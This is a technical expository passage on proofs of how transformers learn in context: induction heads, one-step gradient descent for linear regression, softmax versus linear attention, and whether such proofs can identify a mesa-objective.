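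*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent can learn causal structure in a simplified setting. In the simplest version of the task, each sequence has its own random rules about which token tends to follow which, so *a* might usually lead to *b* in one sequence and to *c* in another. To predict what comes after a final *a*, the network has to find the earlier occurrences of *a* in the same sequence and count what followed them. In the general version, each token depends on at most one earlier position, called its parent, which need not be the one just before it. The arrangement of parents is the same in every sequence, but it isn't given to the network.

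The proof explains why the first layer finds the parents. For each pair of positions, the gradient depends on how much information the earlier token carries about the later one. A grandparent can influence a token only through the token's parent, and some of the information is lost on the way. Each token's attention to its parent therefore grows faster than its attention to any other position, until nearly all of its attention is on the parent. Once the second layer is also trained, the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. The proof also guarantees that the network can handle a limited distribution shift, in which the rules differ from those in training but the arrangement of parents stays the same and no token is too unlikely to follow another.

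Nichani and colleagues first trained the full two-layer network and saw that nearly all its weights stayed small, except in three blocks. They then fixed this pattern, setting the other entries to zero and the output block to its final form. Their theorem shows that training the remaining two blocks, one after the other, fills them correctly. It does not prove that the other weights stay small when the full network is trained, which they only observed. For tasks where tokens have several parents, they constructed a network with several attention heads that solves the task and observed that training arrives at it, but did not prove that it does.

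*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives more of the pattern from the training itself. Each prompt consists of $N$ pairs of an item and its label, followed by one of the items again, and the network has to produce that item's label. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors with $D$ entries. The network has two softmax attention layers and $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D=64$. The paper proves that if all the weights start at zero and gradient descent runs on the population loss, 19 numbers are enough to describe the whole network at every moment of training, however large $D$ is.

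The argument uses symmetry. If the data distribution has no preferred direction, rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves it unchanged, so the average gradient can't change either. For a block that compares items with items, the only matrices unaffected by every rotation are multiples of the identity, so a single number describes the whole block. Similar arguments show that every other block is either zero or described by one or two numbers. The initial weights have this form and each update preserves it, so the weights never leave the 19-dimensional subspace. This result excludes a huge number of conceivable algorithms without our having to list them. But it depends on the data being perfectly symmetric, and the words of a real language are not symmetric in this way.

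In the experiments of Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 numbers became large. In the first layer, $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its own item. Then $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and $\gamma$ passes that label to the output. Together they form an induction head, and the loss dropped as they grew. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the three grew in much the same way, but slightly faster. The reduction from $28D^2$ numbers to 19 is a theorem, but the finding that three are enough is experimental.

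A further theorem about the three-parameter network assumes gradient flow, input vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and a final item that always comes from the last pair. It shows that $\gamma$ always exceeds ½ first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time to reach ½ grows in proportion to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for the other two, so the induction head takes about four times as long to form when the prompt has twice as many pairs. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the prompt. The right label makes up only about $1/N$ of the labels, but this is enough for $\gamma$ to start growing. The second layer has to learn from what the untrained first layer retrieves, which is again diluted by a factor of about $N$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, the first layer receives a strong gradient and $\alpha$ soon follows.

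This theorem establishes when the induction head forms, but it can't show that training favors an induction head over something else, because the researchers removed the other 16 numbers beforehand. Its threshold is also low. The network counts as having an induction head once $\alpha$ reaches ½, when a label gives its own item only $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ times as much attention as any other token. In a prompt with 16 pairs, the last label then puts about 5% of its attention on its own item, compared with 3% before training, so the first layer still retrieves mostly irrelevant tokens.

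Researchers have reported that induction heads appear suddenly in language models, but time bounds of this sort don't settle whether they do. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out that a true jump and a fast but smooth change could both satisfy such bounds. They instead calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior distribution over weights, without following the weights during training or establishing whether an optimiser would reach that pattern. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics and covers the first layer's job of copying the previous token. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying at around 300 training sequences, whereas with linear attention the network first learns to attend evenly and then shifts gradually towards copying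 as the data increase. Lavie and colleagues found the same contrast in networks trained with Adam, another standard optimiser. Both kinds of attention end up copying the previous token, but using a proof about linear attention to predict how suddenly a softmax transformer acquires this ability would give the wrong answer.

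## Proofs that a one-layer transformer learns a regression algorithm

An induction head copies a token already in the prompt, but in a regression problem the answer usually isn't there, so the network has to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about one layer of linear attention trained on such a problem. Their formula for the trained weights also determines what the layer does with a prompt unlike any in training.

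### The task and the starting weights

Each training prompt is a small regression problem with a vector $w$ of $d$ slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its $N$ inputs and a query $x_q$ are drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much the entries of an input vary, separately and together. Each input $x_i$ has the label $y_i=w^\top x_i$, without noise. The slopes change from prompt to prompt, but $\Lambda$ stays the same. The layer has to predict $w^\top x_q$, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all possible prompts.

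At the start, every weight is zero except in two places. The weight $a$ that passes on the $y$ values starts at a small positive number $\sigma$. The $d\times d$ block $B$ that compares inputs with the query starts at $\sigma$ times a matrix of the form $\Theta\Theta^\top$, scaled so that its squared entries sum to one. A random matrix times its own transpose has this form, so the start can be random, but it differs from the usual practice of drawing every weight independently. With the other weights at zero, the layer predicts

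$$\hat y = a\,\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} B\,x_q$$

### One input variable

Suppose that $d=1$ and the inputs have variance 1. Then $B$ is a single number $b$, and because $y_i=wx_i$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = ab\,S\,w x_q,\qquad S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^2$$

The layer acts as if the slope were $abS$ times its true value. On average $S$ is 1, but it varies from prompt to prompt. For normal inputs its variance is $2/N$, so the average of $S^2$ is $1+2/N$. Since $w$ and $x_q$ both have an average square of 1 and are independent of $S$, the population loss is

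$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(abS-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\Big[\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)(ab)^2-2ab+1\Big]$$

This is a parabola in the product $ab$, with its lowest point at

$$ab=\frac{1}{1+2/N}$$

With $N=10$ the learned multiplier is $1/1.2\approx0.83$. In a long test prompt $S$ is close to 1, so the layer uses about 0.83 of the true slope. A multiplier of 1 would give the right slope on average, but it would overshoot badly whenever $S$ was large, and squared error penalizes large misses disproportionately.

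For $N=10$, gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(1-1.2\,ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(1-1.2\,ab)$$

Apart from the factor 1.2, these equations match those of the network $f(x)=uvx$, whose training has an exact solution. Again, $a^2-b^2$ never changes. The prescribed start has $a=b=\sigma$, so the two weights stay equal and positive and approach $\sqrt{1/1.2}\approx0.913$.

The trained layer has the lowest loss that its architecture allows, but it is not very accurate. On prompts with ten examples, its slope has a root-mean-square relative error of about 41%. Least squares would make no error, because without noise a single example determines the slope as $y/x$. The layer would have to divide by $S$ to do the same, but linear attention can only multiply and add.

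### The proof in any number of dimensions

In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that the product $aB$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$, where

$$\Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a single input with variance 1, $\Gamma$ is $1+2/N$, as above. The difficulty is that the prediction multiplies weights by each other, so the loss isn't convex. It has a saddle point at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum.

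The proof first shows that the other weights stay at zero. Some don't affect the prediction. For the rest, every term in the gradient contains the slope vector $w$ an odd number of times (once or three times), so it changes sign when $w$ does. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the terms average to zero. This leaves $d^2+1$ coupled equations, or 401 for inputs with 20 entries.

On the remaining weights, the loss exceeds its minimum by

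$$L-L_{\min}=\tfrac12\,\Big\|\Gamma^{1/2}\big(a\,\Lambda^{1/2}B\Lambda^{1/2}-\Lambda\Gamma^{-1}\big)\Big\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The right-hand side is zero only if $aB=\Gamma^{-1}$, so every minimum gives the same predictions. It remains to show that the flow gets there, and for this the proof needs a conservation law and a way to keep the flow off the saddle point.

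The conservation law is the matrix version of the constant difference $a^2-b^2$. The scaling of $\Theta\Theta^\top$ makes $a^2$ equal to the sum of the squared entries of $B$ at the start, and gradient flow preserves this equality. To reach the saddle point, the flow would have to bring $a$ to zero. A layer with $a=0$ predicts 0 for every prompt. If $\sigma$ is small enough that $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ is below 2, the initial loss is lower than the loss of such a layer. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so $a$ can never reach zero, and the paper strengthens this to a positive lower bound on $a$ that holds at all times.

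With that bound, Zhang and colleagues derive a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which relates the steepness of the loss to its distance from the minimum:

$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(L-L_{\min}),\qquad \mu>0$$

The gradient can therefore be zero only at a minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. The product $aB$ then converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$, and the conservation law determines how it divides between $a$ and $B$.

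These bounds are conservative in the one-dimensional case. With $N=10$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula for $\mu$ gives about 0.024, which guarantees that the excess loss falls to a hundredth of its starting value by time 193. The exact solution reaches that level by time 3.3. The condition on $\sigma$ requires it to be below about 1.29, but in one dimension the flow reaches the minimum from any positive $\sigma$.

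### The learned algorithm

For a test prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the direction of the first gradient descent step when fitting a linear model to the prompt, starting from zero slopes. The layer takes one such step, preconditioned by $\Gamma^{-1}$, which adjusts the length of the step in each direction to the variance of the inputs. (Whether the squared error of that linear model is therefore the layer's objective is a separate question.) Least squares has almost the same formula, but it replaces $\Gamma$, which is fixed after training and depends on the training distribution, with the matrix $\frac1M\sum x_ix_i^\top$, computed from each prompt.

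Since $\Gamma$ is not quite $\Lambda$, the layer underestimates slopes even on long prompts from the training distribution. With two independent inputs of variances 1 and 0.1 and ten examples per training prompt, the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are 1.21 and 0.22, so the layer's estimate is 0.83 times the true slope for the first input but only 0.45 times for the second. The bias grows with the number of inputs and shrinks as training prompts get longer. With 20 inputs of variance 1, the estimates are 0.66 times the true slopes after training on prompts with 40 examples and 0.83 times after training on prompts with 100.

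Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by the sum of two terms. One shrinks like $1/M$, where $M$ is the length of the test prompt, and the other shrinks like $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the length of the training prompts, so lengthening the test prompt doesn't reduce the second term.

### Where the algorithm fails

The formula for the prediction also applies to prompts from outside the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues examine three kinds of distribution shift, and the layer tolerates two of them if its training and test prompts are long enough. The first is a change in how the labels are generated. The slopes can be any fixed vector, however unlikely in training, and the labels can contain noise. The labels can also depend on the inputs nonlinearly, in which case the layer approaches the best linear predictor. In the second, the query comes from a different distribution than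 the examples. This has little effect in a long prompt, but in a short one the query may point in a direction that no example covers. If the training inputs had equal variance in all directions and the query is at right angles to every example, the prediction is exactly zero.

The layer predicts incorrectly when the distribution of the example inputs changes. In the one-dimensional case with $N=10$, suppose the input variance in a long test prompt is 4 instead of 1. Then $S$ is about 4, and the layer uses $4/1.2\approx3.33$ times the true slope. Least squares would still get the slope right, because it would divide by 4 instead of 1.2.

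One theorem therefore establishes both the algorithm the layer has learned and the inputs on which it fails. With a single input variable and no noise, the layer's slope is $S/1.2$ times the true slope, so it is within 10% of the true slope when, and only when, $S$ lies between 1.08 and 1.32. A user can compute $S$ from a prompt's example inputs before relying on the answer. A certificate that the layer has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution would also be true, but it wouldn't show that the layer fails on inputs with variance 4.

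Tests can also miss the difference. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Garg and colleagues in which full transformers trained on prompts of this kind made predictions very similar to those of least squares. When Garg and colleagues scaled the inputs, the predictions went wrong, as they do for the linear layer.

### Training on varied inputs

Zhang and colleagues prove a second convergence theorem for training on varied input distributions, a possible remedy similar to placing the coin randomly in some CoinRun levels. Each training prompt has its own randomly drawn input variances. Gradient flow from a suitable start again reaches a global minimum, but the trained layer still fails.

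To see why, take one input variable and very long prompts, so that $S$ equals the prompt's variance $\lambda$. If $p$ is the product $ab$, the loss is half the average of $\lambda(p\lambda-1)^2$. The first factor appears because the query has variance $\lambda$ too. The loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example where the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The two averages are then 2 and 6, so $p=1/3$, and in a prompt with variance $\lambda$ the layer uses $\lambda/3$ times the true slope. This slope is correct only if $\lambda=3$, and only about 5% of training prompts have a variance of 3 or more. Rare high-variance prompts dominate the loss, so training improves the fit on them at the expense of accuracy on the others.

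The correct multiplier is $1/\lambda$, which changes with the prompt, but this layer must use the same $p$ for every prompt. However varied the data, the layer can't learn an algorithm that its architecture can't express. By contrast, the network in Kawata and colleagues' copying task could represent both the shortcut and the induction head, so the variety of the data could determine which one it learned.

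Zhang and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on regression prompts with 20 input variables and 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some networks only on inputs with variance 1 and others on inputs with randomly drawn variances. The networks trained on fixed variances also predicted well on random ones at the original scale, which the linear layer can't do, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped at the larger scales, but at a factor of 9 the networks still did worse than least squares.

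The GPT-2 networks' error also rose sharply when a test prompt had more examples than the training prompts, which the theorem doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position encodings, the learned vectors that mark each token's position. Training never updates the vectors for positions beyond the longest training prompt, so these keep their random starting values. The linear attention analysed in the theorem has no position encodings, and longer prompts only make it more accurate.

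### Why the minimum is a single step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study almost the same layer but add noise to the labels. Their theorems concern the minimum and not the path to it. If all inputs have variance 1 and are independent, any weights with the lowest possible loss implement one step of gradient descent:

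$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$$

Their proof explains why the minimum has this form. With noisy labels, the best possible predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large slopes. Mahankali and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's slopes and those of ridge regression. One layer of linear attention can't compute the matrix inverse that ridge regression requires, and the closest it can get is a single gradient step with the right learning rate $\eta$.

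The paper gives $\eta$ as a ratio of two averages. For one input variable and noise of variance $s^2$, the ratio simplifies to

$$\eta=\frac{1}{N+2+s^2}$$

With $N=10$ and no noise, this is $1/12$, which is the multiplier 0.83 divided by the ten examples, so the two papers agree. Noise of variance 1 lowers the value to $1/13$.

The two layers differ in whether they divide the sum over examples by the number of examples, and this matters a great deal for a certificate. The layer of Mahankali and colleagues doesn't divide, because their test prompts are always as long as their training prompts. When trained and tested on prompts with ten examples and noise of variance 1, it predicts with a slope that averages $10/13\approx0.77$ of the true slope. With twenty examples and the same weights, the average would be 1.54 times the true slope. The layer of Zhang and colleagues does divide, so it doesn't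 have this problem.

If the inputs have unequal variances, the lowest-loss weights implement a preconditioned gradient descent step, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Changing the labels has much less effect. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the lowest-loss layer still takes one step of gradient descent on a linear model when the training labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network of any depth. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. Zhang and colleagues consider nonlinear labels only in test prompts, after training on linear labels.

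### More than one step

If one layer performs one step, a deeper network might perform several. Mahankali and colleagues report that Ahn and colleagues proved this for a restricted form of two-layer network, whose lowest-loss weights implement two preconditioned steps. That theorem also concerns the minimum of the loss, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

A looped transformer is easier to analyse because it applies one layer repeatedly with the same weights, just as gradient descent repeats one update. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), by Gatmiry and colleagues, studies whether training can find such an algorithm, not just whether the network can represent it, so its result covers the path training takes as well as the minimum of the loss.

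*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss guaranteed by Gatmiry and colleagues was no better than the loss of a network that takes a single step. Its improved analysis, also for gradient flow, shows that with two or more loops, the looped network's loss is asymptotically strictly lower than that of one layer used once. The loss can become arbitrarily small if the number of loops grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of input variables.

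Repeated steps also change the inputs on which the algorithm fails. For one input variable, $k$ steps of gradient descent with step size $p$ turn the true slope $w$ into the estimate

$$\big(1-(1-pS)^k\big)\,w$$

With $p=0.2$ and ten steps, values chosen for illustration rather than obtained from training, the estimate is 0.89 of the true slope when $S=1$ and almost exactly right when $S=4$. The shift that caused errors in the single-step layer therefore does not make this estimate worse. But when $S$ exceeds 10, each step overshoots by more than the last, and at $S=12$ the estimate is about $-28$ times the true slope. A network that implements this algorithm is reliable on a wider range of inputs than the one-step layer, but its errors outside that range can be much larger.

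### Softmax attention and nonlinear tasks

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares gradient flow for a softmax layer on finite prompts with gradient flow for linear attention on infinitely long prompts. In the infinite case, the flow reaches the lowest error any predictor could achieve on the regression task.

The connection is easy to verify when inputs are scalars drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\lambda$. A softmax layer with parameters $a$ and $b$ gives an example with input $x$ a weight proportional to $e^{b x x_q}$. In an infinitely long prompt, the weighted average of the inputs is $\lambda b x_q$, so the layer predicts $ab\lambda\, w x_q$. Linear attention makes the same prediction when $S=\lambda$, so in this limit softmax attention still fails on inputs whose variance differs from that in training. If training at variance 1 has made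 $ab=1$, the layer predicts four times the true slope on inputs with variance 4.

On a finite prompt, the layer's prediction can be far from this limit. If $a=b=1$, the variance is 4 and the query is 2, the weighted average in the limit is 8, which is four standard deviations from the mean. Only about one example in 30,000 is that large. A prompt with a hundred examples will hardly ever contain one, so the layer's prediction will usually be smaller than the limit.

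With different data, a softmax layer learns a different algorithm. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, train one softmax layer by ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero, with the value weights held fixed. The inputs come from a finite set of $K$ distinct vectors. The labels come from a function that varies from prompt to prompt. It can be nonlinear, but its values at any two inputs differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between those inputs. They prove that training reaches nearly zero loss in a polynomial number of steps.

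The trained layer puts nearly all its attention on the examples whose input matches the query and returns their labels. Because it looks up the answer instead of fitting a model to the examples, it can handle functions that weren't in its training data. Li and colleagues describe two phases of training. Attention to the matching examples first grows quickly and then slowly approaches 1, while attention to the others fades with some oscillation. The constant $L$ affects how quickly this happens, with different behaviour above and below a threshold, but doesn't change which algorithm the layer learns.

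The theorem requires prompts of length at least of order $K^3$, so that every input vector occurs about as often as expected. For 100 vectors, that would be about a million examples, up to a constant factor. Because softmax weights are positive and sum to one, the layer's answer always lies between the smallest and largest labels in the prompt. Given the examples 2 → 6, 5 → 15 and 1 → 3, its answer to the query 10 can't exceed 15, whereas one step of gradient descent can give the correct answer, 30, if its step size suits the inputs.

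Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, extend the comparison to classification tasks. They find that softmax transformers still perform a form of gradient descent, but on functions more flexible than a linear model, and with a learning rate that adapts to the prompt. The linear layer of Zhang and colleagues has a fixed learning rate, which is why it makes errors on inputs with variance 4.

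Nearly all of these softmax results concern a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two earlier studies of training with several softmax layers, one by Nichani and colleagues, and both train the attention layers one at a time.

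## Whether a proof about weights can identify an objective

After training, the layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model. It is tempting to conclude that the squared error is the layer's own objective. In their work on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues turned this idea into the mesa-optimisation hypothesis. They propose that training a transformer to predict the next item of a sequence installs a learning algorithm in it. As the transformer reads the items $s_1, s_2, \dots$, it fits a linear model $\Phi$ to them, using the gradient of

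$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\|^2$$

It then applies $\Phi$ to the current item to predict the next. If a proof could show that training produces this objective, it might certify an objective as well as an algorithm. The argument would need four premises:

1. Training reaches these weights.
2. The weights compute this map from inputs to outputs.
3. The map optimises this objective.
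4. The model pursues that objective in new situations.

### Sequences that follow a linear rule

The theorem that comes closest to completing this argument is in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues. Their data are sequences of vectors that obey $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$. Each sequence has its own random diagonal matrix $W$, whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each entry of the vector rotates by a fixed angle at every step and its magnitude stays constant. One layer of linear attention has to predict each vector from the ones before it.

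Each token contains the current vector, the previous vector and an empty slot for the prediction. An ordinary transformer would have to assemble such tokens itself, and von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that it can. In trained transformers with seven softmax layers, they could use a linear formula to recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

Training is gradient flow on the population loss. At the start, all the weights that affect the prediction are zero except for two blocks, which are multiples $aI$ and $bI$ of the identity matrix. The theorem also needs a condition on the first vector of each sequence: the average of a product of its entries must be zero whenever some entry occurs in the product exactly once. Independent entries with mean zero satisfy this, provided that their higher moments are finite. The condition keeps the gradient of every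 other weight at zero, so only $a$ and $b$ change:

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=b\,(c_2-c_1ab),\qquad \frac{db}{d\tau}=a\,(c_2-c_1ab)$$

The positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the data. Apart from them, these are the equations of the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, so $ab$ approaches $c_2/c_1$ unless the start lies on the line $a=-b$. The trained layer then predicts

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\hat W x_t,\qquad \hat W=\frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^*$$

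where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The sum is the negative gradient of $L_t$ at $\Phi=0$. The layer therefore estimates $W$ by taking one step of gradient descent on $L_t$, starting from zero.

This estimate can be poor. Suppose the vectors have a single entry and the first one comes from a standard normal distribution. Every $x_ix_i^*$ then equals $x_1^2$, so the layer predicts $ab\,x_1^2$ times the correct next item. Training minimises the average of $x_1^2(ab\,x_1^2-1)^2$, which gives

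$$ab=\frac{\mathbb E[x_1^4]}{\mathbb E[x_1^6]}=\frac{3}{15}=\frac15$$

Since $x_1^2$ averages 1, the prediction averages a fifth of the correct value. Zheng and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds for normally distributed vectors of any dimension and variance when the training sequences are long, and that longer test sequences don't help. Least squares would recover the rule exactly from the first two items.

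They also give the exact condition under which the layer does recover the rule. The condition holds, for example, when the first vector has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, but not for normal, gamma or Poisson distributions.

To test dropping the condition on the first vector, they fix that vector as all ones. If they also force the two blocks to stay diagonal, the trained layer again performs one step of gradient descent. They prove that without this constraint the limit does not have the required form, so the layer does not perform plain gradient descent on $L_t$. In their simulation, the blocks filled up with nonzero entries but kept strong diagonals, which they interpret as a preconditioned step. The negative proof covers only the all-ones vector. The diagonal starting weights seem to matter less. In simulations with normally distributed starting weights, both blocks still became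 diagonal, although their diagonal entries were no longer all equal.

For this layer, there is a proof that training reaches certain weights, and simple algebra shows which map those weights compute on every input, including inputs outside the training distribution. We don't have comparable support for either step in a language model.

### Do language models run gradient descent on their prompts?

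In an early paper, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training that leaves the weights unchanged. Their argument starts from an algebraic similarity. Gradient descent on a linear layer adds a sum of products of vectors to its weight matrix, and linear attention applies a sum of the same form, built from the prompt's values and keys, to the query. They also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on several tasks and reported that the two behave similarly.

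The algebra holds for any linear attention layer, even one with random weights, so it can't show that training has produced a learner. The experiments are more informative, but their fine-tuning took only one step per example and changed only the key and value weights. Both choices make the fine-tuning more like in-context learning from the outset.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a more general equivalence in *Learning without training*. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer passes into a feed-forward network. Removing some context from the prompt and adding a suitable matrix to the first weights of that network leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose the weight is a single number, 2, and attention passes on 1 without the context and 1.5 with it. The output with the context is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and a weight of 3 gives the same output without the context. As the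 prompt gets longer, the matching weight changes step by step, and these steps can be written as gradient descent.

Dherin and colleagues caution that the equivalent weight update is never computed on the hardware and that the theorem also holds for untrained networks. They add that any sequence of weights, whatever produced it, can be written as gradient descent on some series of linear losses. In their view, the informative part is the particular gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, they recover one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss, but this is a representation theorem, not a result about training.

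*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) is the most detailed case against the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer simulate gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights. The experiments supporting the gradient descent account mostly use small transformers trained only on regression prompts, which is very different from predicting text. Shen and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence about real models, of unequal strength.

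In the hand-built construction, more than 99.99% of the entries of the query and key matrices are zero, whereas the matrices of the language model LLaMa contain far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence that the two compute different things, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

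Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order can't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably with the order. They varied less after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but some layers could still perform an approximate gradient step while others introduce the dependence on order.

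Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning either the whole model or the value matrix in one layer. Two in-context runs with the same examples in different orders agreed more with each other than with the fine-tuned models. But most pairs of fine-tuned models also agreed little with each other, so low agreement alone can't show that two procedures differ in kind. The researchers could not search every subset of weights that might serve as the inner model, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

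Researchers still seem to disagree about the extent to which pretrained transformers implement gradient descent. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which studies how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 perform regression from examples in a prompt, calls it a topic of debate. *Context Collapse* (2026) adopts the gradient-descent view as one of two theoretical perspectives, but the supporting results it cites come from transformers trained on regression tasks. Pretrained models very probably don't all learn every task in context by gradient descent. Some parts of some language models may do something similar, but a proof about a one-layer network can't settle whether they do.

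### One step, more than one objective

Suppose, though, that somebody proved which map a model computes. The objective would still be open, and the four-line prompt 2 → 6, 5 → 15, 1 → 3, 4 → is enough to see why. Let $m$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the examples. One step of size $\eta$ on half the average squared error, starting from zero, gives the slope $w=\eta m$. Now consider a different objective:

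$$J(w)=-m\cdot w+\frac{|w|^2}{2\eta}$$

The gradient of $J$ is $-m+w/\eta$, which is zero exactly when $w=\eta m$. The layer's single step towards lower squared error therefore reaches the exact minimum of $J$ for every prompt. $J$ rewards slopes that point in the same direction as $m$ and penalises large slopes, but it has no term for the spread of the inputs.

For the four-line prompt, $m$ is 30 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so $J(w)=5w^2-30w$. Half the average squared error is $5w^2-30w+45$, which differs from $J$ only by a constant, so both are lowest at $w=3$. If we double the inputs and keep the rule $y=3x$, the average of $y_ix_i$ becomes 120 and the layer uses a slope of 12. This slope exactly minimises the new $J$, $5w^2-120w$, but half the average squared error is now $20(w-3)^2$, which the step has raised from 180 to 1,620. The formula for the map is therefore compatible with the layer being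 a poor optimiser of squared error, which can make its objective nine times worse, and with it being a perfect optimiser of $J$.

The same thing happens in Zheng and colleagues' theorem. In the one-dimensional example, a step multiplies the in-context loss by $(1-x_1^2/5)^2$. This factor is 0.64 when $x_1=1$, so most of the loss remains, and 4.84 when $x_1=4$. The loss rises whenever $x_1^2$ exceeds 10, which happens in about one training sequence in 640.

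Many more losses are candidates, because a single step from zero depends only on the gradient at zero. Any loss with gradient $-m$ at that point gives the same step, including the linear loss $-m\cdot w$, which has no minimum. Dherin and colleagues describe a general version of this problem when they remark that any sequence of updates is gradient descent on some linear losses.

A deeper network could narrow the choice of objectives. If it takes many steps and they converge, its answer approaches the least-squares answer, which $J$ no longer fits. Von Oswald and colleagues construct weights for a many-layer linear transformer that approaches the minimum of a squared error with a penalty on large parameters. A proof that training reaches such weights would exclude many rival objectives, but two objectives with the same minimum on every prompt would still produce the same answers.

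Another option is to look for the objective inside the network. The linear layer doesn't compare candidate slopes or calculate the squared error of any of them. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search and an explicit objective, so it is doubtful that the layer qualifies, although the theorem uses the term. The theorem certifies a weaker property, that the layer's output equals the result of an optimisation step.

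A designer could try to avoid the problem by building the objective into the architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer" that solves a least-squares problem on the sequence so far. *MesaNet* (2025) reports experiments on 400-million-parameter models that use such layers, with an iterative solver that runs for up to 30 steps. Training with somewhat fewer steps made the models slightly worse, and cutting them to five raised the loss substantially, so the quality of the inner solution apparently matters in these models.

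But a built-in objective doesn't always explain why a network works. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, study layers that contain a small inner network. While the model reads its input, the layer trains this inner network to map each token's key to its value. The usual explanation is that the inner network memorises these pairs and the query then retrieves what it needs. If so, better memorisation should help. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of inner training steps in finished models, the inner loss fell but performance on the actual task got worse. (Unlike the *MesaNet* experiments, this changed the number of steps only after training, so the rest of the model had no chance to adapt.)

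They then reversed the inner updates, so that each one raised the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.43 to 16.19. An image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%, and a model that generates new views of a scene became very slightly worse. Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that a broad class of such layers is equivalent to a form of linear attention with learned features. Training can compensate for the reversed sign by reversing the values too. Anyone who read the objective from these models' source code would correctly identify what the inner loop minimises, but would be mistaken to conclude that minimising it makes the models perform well.

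### Inferring a reward from behaviour

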